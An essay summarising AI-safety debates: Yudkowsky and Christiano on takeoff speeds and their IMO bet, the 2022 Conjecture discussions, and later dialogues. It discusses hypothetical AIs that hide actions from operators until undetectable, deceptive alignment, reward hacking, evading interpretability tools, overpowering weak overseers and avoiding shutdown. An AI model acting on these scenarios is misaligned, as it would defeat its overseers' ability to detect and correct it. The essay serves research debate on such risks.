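Ngo hoped for a long period of half-capable AI, and Shah hoped that ordinary techniques would have time to improve. Both hopes depend on how quickly AI becomes powerful, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about for years. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed objections to Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds as he read it, and the two then argued until after midnight. Cotra, Shulman and Ngo joined later sessions in September, and the last long exchange took place on 4 November. MIRI (2021) published the transcript of the 14 September conversation on 22 November.

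Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution, with each new technology making others possible. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay repeated Hanson's mistake. He expected people who found the essay convincing to be surprised by AI again, as he believed Hanson's readers had been by AlphaGo and GPT-3.

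### Soft and hard takeoff

In a soft takeoff, AI's impact on the world grows continuously over years, while in a hard takeoff AI jumps suddenly to world-changing ability. Christiano's essay proposed a test to distinguish them. If takeoff is soft, the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 to 4% annual growth, the current rate Christiano assumed, doubling takes about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, so even Christiano's soft takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

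Christiano argued that a soft takeoff means AI matters sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because, he said, people who expect a soft takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later in calendar time, and sooner only relative to superintelligence. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

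Speed matters for alignment because it determines whether researchers can test their methods on weaker systems first. If systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones exist for years beforehand, researchers can see their methods fail without the failure killing everyone. After a sudden jump in capability, even the first serious test may risk a failure that severe. Christiano thought the basic reason to fear misaligned AI had almost nothing to do with speed, but he agreed that a fast takeoff makes preparing in advance more valuable.

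Yudkowsky doubted that a soft takeoff would help much. He gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It would expect to be caught, so it would behave well until it could hide everything. Its ability to hide its actions could improve gradually while its behaviour changed suddenly. If he is right, years of testing on weaker systems would produce reassuring results. But the argument assumes that the AI already has aims it wants to hide, and researchers could look for such aims during those years.

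Christiano described takeoff as an acceleration of AI research. He said that at some point AI would make the whole field, people and machines together, twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would fail if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, including the effect of any bottlenecks. Yudkowsky then said nobody could measure how fast AI was progressing. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task was falling. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

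On 21 September Cotra asked Christiano and Yudkowsky how long AI might take to get from below human level to far above it, in a range from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because he thought an AI that could do it in two years would come first. Yudkowsky thought anything in the range was possible. He agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so at that rate the world would have more than a decade's warning, though less if AI was speeding up the research by then.

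### Prototypes that change little

Yudkowsky argued that an early version with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10%. He pointed out that nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also gave the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions. In a nearly identical pile where the average is 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it.

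Yudkowsky also thought that laws and institutions would limit the economic effect of early AI. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. An AI that could build houses would face the same restrictions as human builders. He therefore expected AI to add little to economic growth until it was powerful enough to get round governments. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and computers left plenty of room for growth, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

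Cotra explained the disagreement by analogy with the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. Yudkowsky compared that flight to the arrival of AGI. Christiano compared it to early deep-learning systems such as AlexNet, which had not changed the world immediately either. He thought AI was now at a stage like the one when engineers were turning flying machines into commercial aircraft. He expected smooth progress in things that many people were trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in things almost nobody was working on, such as how high a machine could fly.

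This made the history of technology important to Christiano's case. AI Impacts had collected records of past inventions, including the sizes of bridges and ships, and looked for sudden jumps. Rob Bensinger of MIRI did not see how the length of bridges could be evidence about whether some algorithm can reason like a human scientist without enormous computing power. Shulman replied that the record is evidence of how useful ideas tend to be distributed. He argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a field, their small advances average into steady progress, and that this had been true of computer science too. A huge leap from a single algorithm would be rare in itself, and Yudkowsky also needed it to happen just as AI was beginning to accelerate its own development, which Shulman called a "separate, additional miracle".

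Shulman is right that the record should lower anyone's estimate of a sudden leap, but we can't tell by how much without some reason to think AI is like the technologies in it. Yudkowsky said he feared AGI more than coal or nuclear weapons because he expected it to be different. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky never seemed to turn this difference into a prediction that anyone could check before the end of the world.

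They looked more closely at Go, because AlphaGo was Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. He first put AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, about six years ahead of that trend. After recalculating with Elo ratings, which are based on game results, he settled on about ten years and admitted that this was a much bigger lead. He still thought it unsurprising that a large laboratory would overtake a field that individual programmers had led.

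On 24 September Christiano said he would be surprised by any clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, would have met that standard when it was new. Christiano checked the original paper, found computing savings of roughly 100 times on one translation test and 10 times on another, and accepted this as evidence against his view. He predicted that such gains would shrink as fields became crowded, and that they would already be below tenfold for machine translation and would be below twofold for the tasks that transform the economy. Yudkowsky expected more gains as big as the transformer's, and thought AGI would take at least one more major insight beyond making existing networks larger.

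Yudkowsky also argued that the decisive project might be small and obscure. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with the transport industry, he argued, and trillions of dollars could likewise flow into AI while the system that ended the world came from a neglected corner of the field. Asked on 4 November whether his view required the path to AGI to run through the mainstream, Christiano said that something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected any approach close to transforming the world to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. This was the clearest crux either man named in these sessions. Outsiders can also track it, because spending and research team sizes are visible years before anyone builds AGI.

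### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden jump was the human species. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery, but they do not build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had argued in his essay that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that usefulness to an economy appeared as a side effect. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he thought usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain had produced a mind that could both chip stone axes and design nuclear plants. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small change brings many abilities at once, and that AI researchers might come across one.

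On 4 November he tried another version of the argument, in which human ancestors grew more intelligent for a very long time without being able to outrun a cheetah. An investor who wanted fast animals would have kept improving cheetahs and ignored humans until they built cars, by which time humans had nearly taken over the planet. In the same way, companies might spend on ordinary robots while general AI looked unprofitable, right up to the end.

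Christiano accepted most of this story but thought it answered the wrong question. His argument depended on early AGI helping people design better robots, and above all better AI, rather than being a better robot than those already in factories. Natural selection had no designers for early humans to help. He expected AI to be mediocre at research before it was excellent at it, and he thought even mediocre help would attract enormous investment. Yudkowsky said that by the time AI could replace human designers, the world would be ending or have already ended.

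The evolutionary comparison gives Yudkowsky some support. Christiano conceded that one species winning so completely looked more like Yudkowsky's model of AI than his own. But rival companies can anticipate a competitor's rise, copy what works and pool their resources, which the species that lost to humans could not do. Shulman added that brain evolution was weak evidence for a fundamental new algorithm, since larger brains and stronger selection for communication and culture might explain much of the change.

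Part of the disagreement was about animals. Christiano believed that a human brain, adapted to an elephant's body, would beat real elephants without tools, because human brains are better at controlling bodies. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered if it was a crux. He had argued that intelligence is worth having only in large quantities, while Christiano thought it was worth having early and for nearly everything. They did not pursue the question further, although Christiano said he would change his mind if experts on animal movement told him he was wrong.

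### A paper that seemed to refute Christiano

On 3 November Yudkowsky brought up a new paper that he thought might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of present-day AI. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. A 2,000-fold improvement by a small team would have been the kind of jump Christiano thought rare.

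The comparison was misleading, because MuZero had also reached higher scores and wasn't designed to learn from so little play. Gwern, a writer who follows AI closely, estimated the true gain over the version of MuZero that needed less play at about four times. Christiano guessed that the best system had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the previous two steps, so he thought another fourfold gain was not unusual. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the claim once the figure fell from thousands to four. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software.

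DeepMind then published similar work, so the small team had not left the large laboratory behind. On 26 November Christiano said his view had made sharper predictions about the size of the gain, DeepMind's matching result and DeepMind's lack of interest in the benchmark. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that observers should trust Christiano's view slightly more. This is the clearest case in the 2021 conversations of either man conceding a point because of evidence.

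Yudkowsky also pointed out that even jerky progress looks slow nearly all the time. If he was right, Christiano would win small points in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win larger ones every year or two. Christiano agreed that one paper proved little and that they needed a portfolio of predictions. To score them fairly, they would have had to write down their probabilities in advance, including for the weeks in which nothing happened. Otherwise each could count only the weeks that supported his view.

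### One story or many

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed as much about how to think about the future as about what would happen. Yudkowsky often spoke of his "mainline", the course of events he thought most likely, described concretely enough for others to question. He complained that advocates of a soft takeoff never offered one. He wanted to know what kind of AI could double the world economy in four years, and why nobody would build something much more dangerous in the meantime.

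He told Shah that people become too hopeful when they combine attractive features of the future without asking whether one set of causes could produce them all. He said their story will be less optimistic once it is consistent about how things work underneath. Someone might hope, for example, that AI will be clever enough to solve alignment, too simple to deceive anyone, and widely available without being dangerous in careless hands. Each of these may be plausible alone, but it doesn't follow that one AI system could plausibly have all of them.

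MIRI ended the series with an open discussion thread. One participant asked why Yudkowsky's opponents so often seemed to say things that were merely not absurd, while Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a complete picture of the world. Christiano replied that he also had a complete picture, but that it gave probabilities instead of a single story. He thought it answered far more questions than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky often said only that the future was hard to predict. Christiano said he imagined many random futures and started again when he noticed an inconsistency. He admitted that nobody can work out every detail of an imagined future, so he relied on intuitions about what was consistent and checked them only occasionally. He attributed much of the apparent difference to communication style.

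Shah gave a similar answer. When he said "maybe X happens", he meant that X had a significant probability, and some of his other remarks were simplified cases meant to make a point. He took talking about the mainline to mean having a confident view of one future that answered many different questions. This seemed to him such an obviously bad way to reason that he suspected he had misunderstood it. Someone who favoured the technique compared it to building a mathematical model, in which you write down the conditions you expect a system to meet and derive what follows from them.

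A defender of Yudkowsky's position illustrated the charge with a toy example: someone who tracks only whether a number is even and whether it is odd may come to believe they can picture a number that is both, unless they sometimes produce an actual number. On this view, few people had ever tested their hopeful futures with a concrete example. Another participant argued that even one adjustable assumption could let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true chance was 100%. Shah objected to the suggestion that he and others left Yudkowsky to find the holes in their proposals. He said he tried to break his own proposals, and that when Yudkowsky pointed to a problem, he usually disagreed with the diagnosis. When Bensinger asked for a detailed story in which things go well, Shah offered one he had written a couple of years earlier, though he said it barely discussed how the AI systems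 would work internally.

The warning about incompatible features is sound. If two features each have a 50% chance, the chance of getting both could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how they are related. But the warning applies to pessimistic stories too, since every step in Yudkowsky's account of how the world ends has to fit with the others. It is also not an objection to probability distributions as such, because a distribution built from consistent futures avoids the mistake. Yudkowsky needed to show that particular optimists had combined incompatible features. He came closest with Shah, when he argued that training could not make an AI both good at planning and willing to accept correction, but that claim was in dispute.

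### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted a bet partly because he was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying reality always surprised people who thought like Christiano. He asked Yudkowsky to say beforehand what would surprise them, and offered to bet on almost any question about AI. Yudkowsky doubted they would find one they disagreed on. Both men thought their own view fitted the present world, so they would look at the same trends and give much the same answer to any short-term question.

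Some of the proposed bets were unworkable. Christiano suggested betting that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before disaster, but if he was wrong, the bet could not pay out until the world was ending. Yudkowsky listed events that would make him think he was living in Christiano's world, including a $10 trillion training run for one model and ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. Neither man expected these soon, and Christiano didn't think many programmers would ever be paid that much.

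Yudkowsky also suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy reached steady growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end was five years away, and 65% if it was further off. A proof before 7% growth would fit Yudkowsky's view slightly better, but the two estimates were too close for it to be strong evidence, and Christiano said a proof would not surprise him much.

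Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement in a written exchange that November. Researchers had set a "grand challenge" of building an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI made startling progress on proofs in 2023 and won gold in 2024. Christiano put that at about 1%, then raised it to 2%, and gave less than 4% for a gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for 2025. He said Christiano's 1% had made him nervous and shifted his overall judgment somewhat, but he thought they should compare the estimates each had reached alone.

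Christiano then went through the previous ten contests, imagining what a very strong automatic prover could do. He judged four out of reach, four tough but possible, and two winnable. He had underestimated how often four problems out of six were enough for gold. He said he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose some points whatever happened.

Christiano set out his final prediction in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance of an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he fixed a rule that usually picked problem 6. He thought the second question was a better measure of what he doubted, since a machine might win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit it, and one of the four contests was fairly likely to be easy.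 He invited Yudkowsky to raise his figure or to bet on the hardest problem. Yudkowsky did neither, so the bet stood at Christiano's 8% against Yudkowsky's 16%.

Neither man expected AI to win. Yudkowsky thought that when forecasters say something is years away, they are reliable about the next two years at most. He had once asked a group of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done within two years. Only one answered, naming a test of language understanding called Winograd schemas, and AI passed it the year after the deadline. Yudkowsky's 16% mainly reflected his unwillingness to be more certain that AI would fail, rather than a view about mathematics.

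### What the bet was worth

The usual way to score two forecasters is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a win would favor Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2. An observer who had trusted both men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the win would count as one "bit" of evidence.

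Christiano had given a 92% probability that AI would not win gold, and Yudkowsky 84%. That outcome would have favored Christiano by a ratio of 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.095, which is 0.13 bits. Christiano rounded this to an eighth of a bit. The payoffs were unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so observers would have learned very little about which of them to trust if AI had failed to win it.

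By their own estimates, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits from the bet on average (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), and Christiano about 0.04. Christiano remarked that people learn only slowly from such bets and that a larger collection would have been better. He first wrote that observers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky if AI won. He then moved the sentence to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

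He also said in advance how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. If his estimates were consistent, his probability of a hard takeoff would have fallen only to about 28% without a gold medal.

### The result

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five of that year's six IMO problems, just enough for gold. The price on the Manifold prediction market tracking the question jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Some readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wondered whether the result met the exact terms. The market later resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky had said he was predicting that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, and it did, so he won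 his bit.

Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest that year by Christiano's rule. His 4% prediction therefore held, but it did not count as a win over Yudkowsky, who had never given a figure for it.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new AI abilities. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team. Five of the 2025 problems scored 25 or less on his scale, where 25 is medium, and the sixth scored 50, which he calls brutal. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad in May 2025, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was much harder.

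By this account, the real advance in 2025 was in reliability. Each system had one attempt, and neither left a logical gap in any of the five proofs. Epoch AI considered this notable because no program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language. The analysis also shows how much chance affected the bet. Christiano had worried in 2022 that an AI might win gold in a year with convenient problems, which is more or less how he lost in 2025.

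Most of this is evidence about when AI reaches a given ability, whereas soft and hard takeoff differ in whether abilities arrive gradually or in a jump. AI's progress at the Olympiad came in steps. AlphaProof solved four problems in 2024, publicly available models earned partial credit in 2025, and experimental models won gold that year. This was much faster than Christiano expected, but each result followed a weaker one, which fits his view that AI progress is gradual. Yudkowsky's theory did not depend on the gold medal either, since he would have been just as pessimistic without it.

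Christiano had warned before the result that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment, or about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky also favoured similar methods for building provers. But he thought a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on steadily enlarging models, so he was ready to raise his estimate of the probability of a hard takeoff. This argument is indirect, and the 2025 result supports it weakly because the result came from general language models.

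A better test had come up in September 2021, when Christiano said it would be significant evidence against his view if, within the next year, DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation quality with a tenth of the computing power. That would have measured the size of a jump in a field where people were already competing. He and Yudkowsky spent part of an afternoon discussing what would count as a fair comparison, but did not agree on terms.

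## The 2022 Conjecture discussions and other moderated exchanges

At the end of 2022, Conjecture set out to repeat the 2021 exercise in a shorter and more uniform format. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the London alignment company that year. Each discussion lasted about two hours, with both participants writing at the same time in a private Slack channel on topics they had agreed on beforehand. The default topic was "How hard is Alignment?", because Conjecture had found that it disagreed with most people about this. Where possible, a moderator helped the participants look for cruxes, kept the conversation moving and summarised their remaining disagreements.

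*Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (2023) explains that Conjecture also gave every participant a veto over publication because people at AI laboratories expected their managers and communications staff to scrutinise anything they said in public. Participants could clarify their remarks, remove whatever they considered dangerous or embarrassing, or withhold the whole transcript.

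### Whether researchers can learn before it matters

Christiano and Alfour talked on 11 December 2022. Alfour thought that companies were racing to build AGI, that people are bad at solving problems like alignment, and that the race left little time to improve. Much of his pessimism came from doubt that researchers could get good feedback. He thought "intelligence", "alignment" and "corrigibility" were too big to study directly, and that people had a poor record of breaking such concepts into testable parts in fields like psychology and philosophy. He also expected what he called phase shifts, in which an AI starts to represent its knowledge or values in a new way, so that methods that had worked in the laboratory might fail.

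In reward hacking, an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly produce this in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies worked, long before an AI could seize power to protect its reward. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a problem, he gave a better than 50% chance that they could study it in the same way. Deceptive alignment is harder to study because a deceptive AI may show no sign of deception in the laboratory, and waiting for a real case would be unsafe. He also thought researchers can usually test the parts of a method early. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, for example, they can check now whether they understand those of weaker models.

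Christiano asked whether Alfour was equally pessimistic about reward hacking. Andrea Miotti, who was moderating lightly, repeated the question, but Alfour never answered. This left open whether they disagreed about feedback in general or only about deception, where Christiano was much less confident.

Alfour's example of a phase shift involved interpretability tools, which researchers use to find concepts inside a neural network. If developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects a forbidden concept, the model may learn to represent that concept in a way the tool does not detect. Christiano replied that researchers could test for this as soon as they had the tool, and that he expected existing models to do it already. He asked why such a change would first appear around the same time as a catastrophe. Alfour said he expected catastrophes to come from changes of this kind. This doesn't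 explain why harmless examples would not appear first.

### Whether an AI supervisor can keep up

Christiano then gave a simple account of how AI could help people supervise AI. Developers take a random sample of an AI's decisions, people judge them with the help of AI assistants, and the verdicts become the AI's reward. If the judging is good enough, any action the AI knows people would reject earns a low reward, so training favours an AI that tries to act well. Christiano saw two main ways for this to fail. The judging, which the assistants are meant to improve, may be too poor, or the AI may be deceptively aligned.

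Alfour answered with a thought experiment in which a supervisor can judge plans that extend one day ahead, and a planner learns not to propose bad ones. Then the planner becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful plan, which the supervisor approves. Christiano said that all the "magic" was in the step where the planner gained its new ability. He asked Alfour for one example of how this might happen, so that he could explain why the supervisor would gain the same ability. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by acting in the world, for instance by searching the internet for teaching techniques and trying ten before finding one that worked.

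After a long exchange, it became clear that Christiano's supervisor and planner were two outputs of one neural network. The planner proposes plans, and the supervisor answers people's questions about them, such as how turning on a machine would affect a room's temperature. Both learn from the same data, so if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor also sees the result. This largely answers the thought experiment, because the planner can't gain an advantage from experiences the supervisor lacks.

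The planner might still understand something that the supervisor does not report, and Christiano said his own work focused on this problem. He argued that training could always select a supervisor that reports what the network believes, and would select a different one only if that one scored better. But people do the scoring, and they could score a convincing false answer higher than a true one.

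### An aligned part of a larger system

Once Alfour understood the design, he raised what became the main crux. A planner that uses notes, tools and other programs becomes part of a larger system. Alfour feared that this system would gradually come to do most of the thinking without the planner noticing, so that aligning the planner would no longer determine what the whole system did. Christiano called this a "buck-passing" problem. If an AI is hard to align only because it will build or join another system that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why that other system is hard to align.

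Alfour drew his explanation from human history, saying that as people acquired writing, formal reasoning, states and markets, their goals moved further and further from those of earlier people. Christiano was not convinced that learning to talk had been an alignment failure. He thought people before writing would have had little reason to worry that it would change human values, because their descendants would have a long time to deal with it. Alfour pointed out that AI changes much faster. Christiano replied that AI would also work on the solution faster, so Alfour needed to show that AI systems would change in ways they were trying to avoid without getting similarly better at preventing it. Alfour agreed that he had to show this, but only about half an hour remained and they moved on.

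Christiano broadly agreed that interpretability, training on human ratings and training on deliberately difficult examples would not help with the risk Alfour described. He also accepted that an AI working with something as simple as pencil and paper could in principle disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". But he thought such problems would become severe only when AI systems were much better than people at reasoning about them, so the priority was to align the first such systems. They agreed that this might be their main crux, and neither put a probability on it.

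### Money, delay and warning signs

Christiano expected laboratories to put 5–50% of total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%. These estimates are hard to compare because the two men counted different things as alignment. Christiano predicted that Alfour would say "that's not real alignment" of much of the spending, and Alfour agreed. Alfour worried more that the money would not buy useful research, since funders find it very hard to tell good alignment work from bad, so he could have accepted Christiano's percentage and been just as pessimistic.

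Christiano and Alfour were closer on how much concern about risk would delay AI development. Christiano expected a delay of three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and of one to two years in the median case where things were going badly. Alfour agreed, and attributed much of the expected delay to concern inside OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which were leading the field.

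The remaining question was what evidence would make companies slow down, since laboratory examples of reward hacking had not. Christiano thought companies had carried on because existing systems really did pose very little risk. He expected more persuasive evidence to combine tests showing that an AI coup had a real chance of success with experiments in which AI systems behaved well until they could overpower a deliberately weak overseer. He thought this would convince DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Alfour expected people to dismiss the experiments as artificial, and thought a real AI would attempt nothing until it was likely to win.

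Christiano also had doubts. He thought companies might accept the evidence but find the problem hard to fix, and then carry on after a short delay. An AI might also be deceptively aligned even if no similar case had ever appeared in the laboratory. Training on human ratings might produce an AI that misbehaves only once it is more capable than people, and experiments with weak overseers would not reveal this failure. Alfour thought it would be easy to demonstrate an AI overpowering a weak overseer. Christiano thought good demonstrations would be very valuable but would persuade few people until AI was plausibly capable of a coup.

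### Shah and Leahy

Shah talked to Leahy the same month, with Akash Wasil moderating. They began with the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a rapid rise in an AI's abilities that breaks its alignment. Leahy expected several such jumps, each starting when an AI became intelligent enough to improve itself in a new way. He thought humans had been through one in the past 10,000 years and perhaps another in the past 150. Shah kept agreeing, and he too expected AI to improve itself in a runaway loop. He asked Leahy to define "sharp left turn" precisely so they could find a disagreement.

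Wasil then asked each of them how likely AI was to escape control and disempower humanity. Leahy said 90%, and Shah said it was less likely than not. Wasil remarked that they had agreed on many of the stated points but still gave very different numbers.

Shah and Leahy disagreed partly because they expected events to happen in a different order. Shah thought an AI would have to pursue goals about as coherently as a human before it could take over the world, and he expected at least a year between reaching that coherence and being able to take over. Until then, people could, with enough effort, verify for themselves whether any one of its decisions was good. If they could keep doing this until AI was about as coherent as a human, he thought they had a reasonable chance of giving it roughly the motives they wanted. Leahy thought a system with GPT-4's computing power and a human's coherence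 might already be AGI, and therefore too late to align. He was less sure than Shah that there would be a year, and he considered a year very short.

Shah described a hopeful version of that year, which he considered plausible but not his main prediction. In this scenario, trained teams with good AI tools would notice every time the system did something they did not want and train it to stop, and being well motivated would turn out to be the simplest way for it to comply. Leahy objected that this came close to saying that people will solve alignment if they develop the tools to solve it. He estimated that at most about 200 people were working on the problem. Shah expected the tools to be developed because "people are trying to do it".

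Leahy and Shah differed most clearly over what would count as progress now. Leahy imagined a language model that sometimes calls violet things lilac. Developers could correct the cases they found, but he wanted a method that guaranteed the right word in cases nobody had checked. Shah did not think developers needed such a guarantee yet. His test was whether they could fix a model that did something bad when it had the knowledge to do something good, and he thought further training usually worked. Shah's test is easier to pass and measure, but it is less informative about an AI that hides its aims, because developers can correct only the behaviour they see.

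### Who could speak in public

Conjecture invited independent researchers and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, ARC and MIRI, giving priority to those at companies building AGI. Conjecture said that most of the people it contacted were very interested, but that many later told it their organisations would not approve. When a reader asked whether this was true of every missing organisation, the organisers admitted that they had overgeneralised. They said that people from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI had not been interested at the time, and that people from Anthropic had cited their company's strict rules on public communication and its worries about publicity.

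One OpenAI researcher completed a discussion, but OpenAI then strongly recommended that the researcher not publish it, and Conjecture did not publish it. A discussion with someone at DeepMind was still awaiting approval when the retrospective appeared. This was presumably the discussion with Shah, which Jimenez (2023) published on 1 May as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*.

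Conjecture also announced that it would soon publish a discussion with John Wentworth, evidently the one independent researcher who had agreed to take part. *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023) lists only the retrospective and the conversations with Christiano and Shah. The series therefore omits Wentworth's disagreements with Conjecture and covers discussions with only two of the at least four people who finished one.

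This makes the series a poor sample of what people in the field believed. It underrepresents employees of the companies closest to building AGI, and nobody can tell which way this biases the record. The OpenAI researcher may have been more optimistic than Christiano or more worried than Alfour. Conjecture suspected that private conversation lets people take inconsistent positions over time, and a veto keeps conversations private. One reader guessed that nervous HR departments and lawyers were a more likely cause of the refusals than any real danger of leaking technical secrets. The veto may still have been worth having, because without it the people at the labs might not have talked at all. Employers did not always prevent public debate, since Ngo of OpenAI and Shah of DeepMind had both appeared in the 2021 logs.

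Conjecture took the pessimistic side in both published discussions, so the series shows how two people responded to one company's worries. Conjecture then paused the project, which had taken a lot of time. It thought it lacked the standing to persuade enough people, and encouraged someone of higher status to try.

### Where an AI's morals would come from

Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky had talked without a moderator earlier in 2022. The most productive of Alexander's prepared questions was about children. A child punished for stealing could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most people seem to acquire some real aversion to theft. Alexander asked why an AI trained in a similar way would learn only to avoid being caught.

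Yudkowsky answered that children are born with parts that a moral upbringing can assemble. He compared this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold does not contain the instructions for making fur, and another species may not grow any in the same conditions. He thought the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human was evidence that upbringing can only activate what is already there. He also saw evidence of built-in machinery in the fact that people are better at spotting cheats than at solving logically identical puzzles about letters and numbers.

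Alexander proposed finding out how evolution had built this machinery and copying it. Yudkowsky replied that the human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities, or about 750 megabytes. If 90% of it is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, evolution has specified a brain of 100 trillion connections in about 7.5 megabytes. Everything else develops as the person learns. AI developers instead adjust an enormous network directly, with no equivalent of a small genome followed by a childhood. Alexander realised that he had been confusing evolution's learning with a child's, which happen at different times by different methods, and said he would have to go back over all his thoughts.

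The calculation is a good reason not to expect AI to acquire morality as children do, but it doesn't show that AI cannot acquire a dependable aversion to harm in some other way. Alexander did not press this point. He asked instead about an AI trained on the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky thought that training could make such an AI do what its developers wanted if they could score everything they cared about, the AI could do no harm during training, and it was later used in exactly the same conditions. He said alignment was hard because no known task that could save the world met these requirements.

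### Later dialogues

Another exchange grew out of notes that Soares wrote on a draft by Karnofsky and later published as *Truth and Advantage*. The two discussed their disagreement on Slack in late 2022 and published a summary, revised by both, rather than a transcript. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky (2023) writes that they probably spent more time on the summary than on the conversation.

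Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and does not reliably refrain from obviously unacceptable acts, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that rewarding AI for ever more impressive results would probably produce such a system. Karnofsky thought there might be safer ways to train an AI that could make real progress on alignment research, but Soares thought the abilities needed for that research would come with the same danger.

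To test this, Karnofsky chose a training method that looked unusually safe. Developers train a model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 to predict text, then use roughly ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it imitate an alignment researcher called Alice. Both men agreed that a completely faithful imitation would be safe. Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, people might get lucky with the first such systems. If the chance was 10% or less, they would need a breakthrough.

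Soares expected the method to fail because the AI would have to imitate Alice on problems that nobody had solved before. To do that, it must be able to ask what it is trying to achieve, find obstacles and remove them. It would learn these habits early, because human behaviour is full of examples of them. The examples of Alice's decency would be much less informative, because a cautious person who secretly wanted to conquer the world would also refrain from murdering strangers for money. Once the AI was working on new problems, it would tend to correct its mistakes in pursuing goals, because it would notice that it was not making progress, but nothing similar would correct its mistakes about what it must never do. Soares was about 85% confident in this argument.

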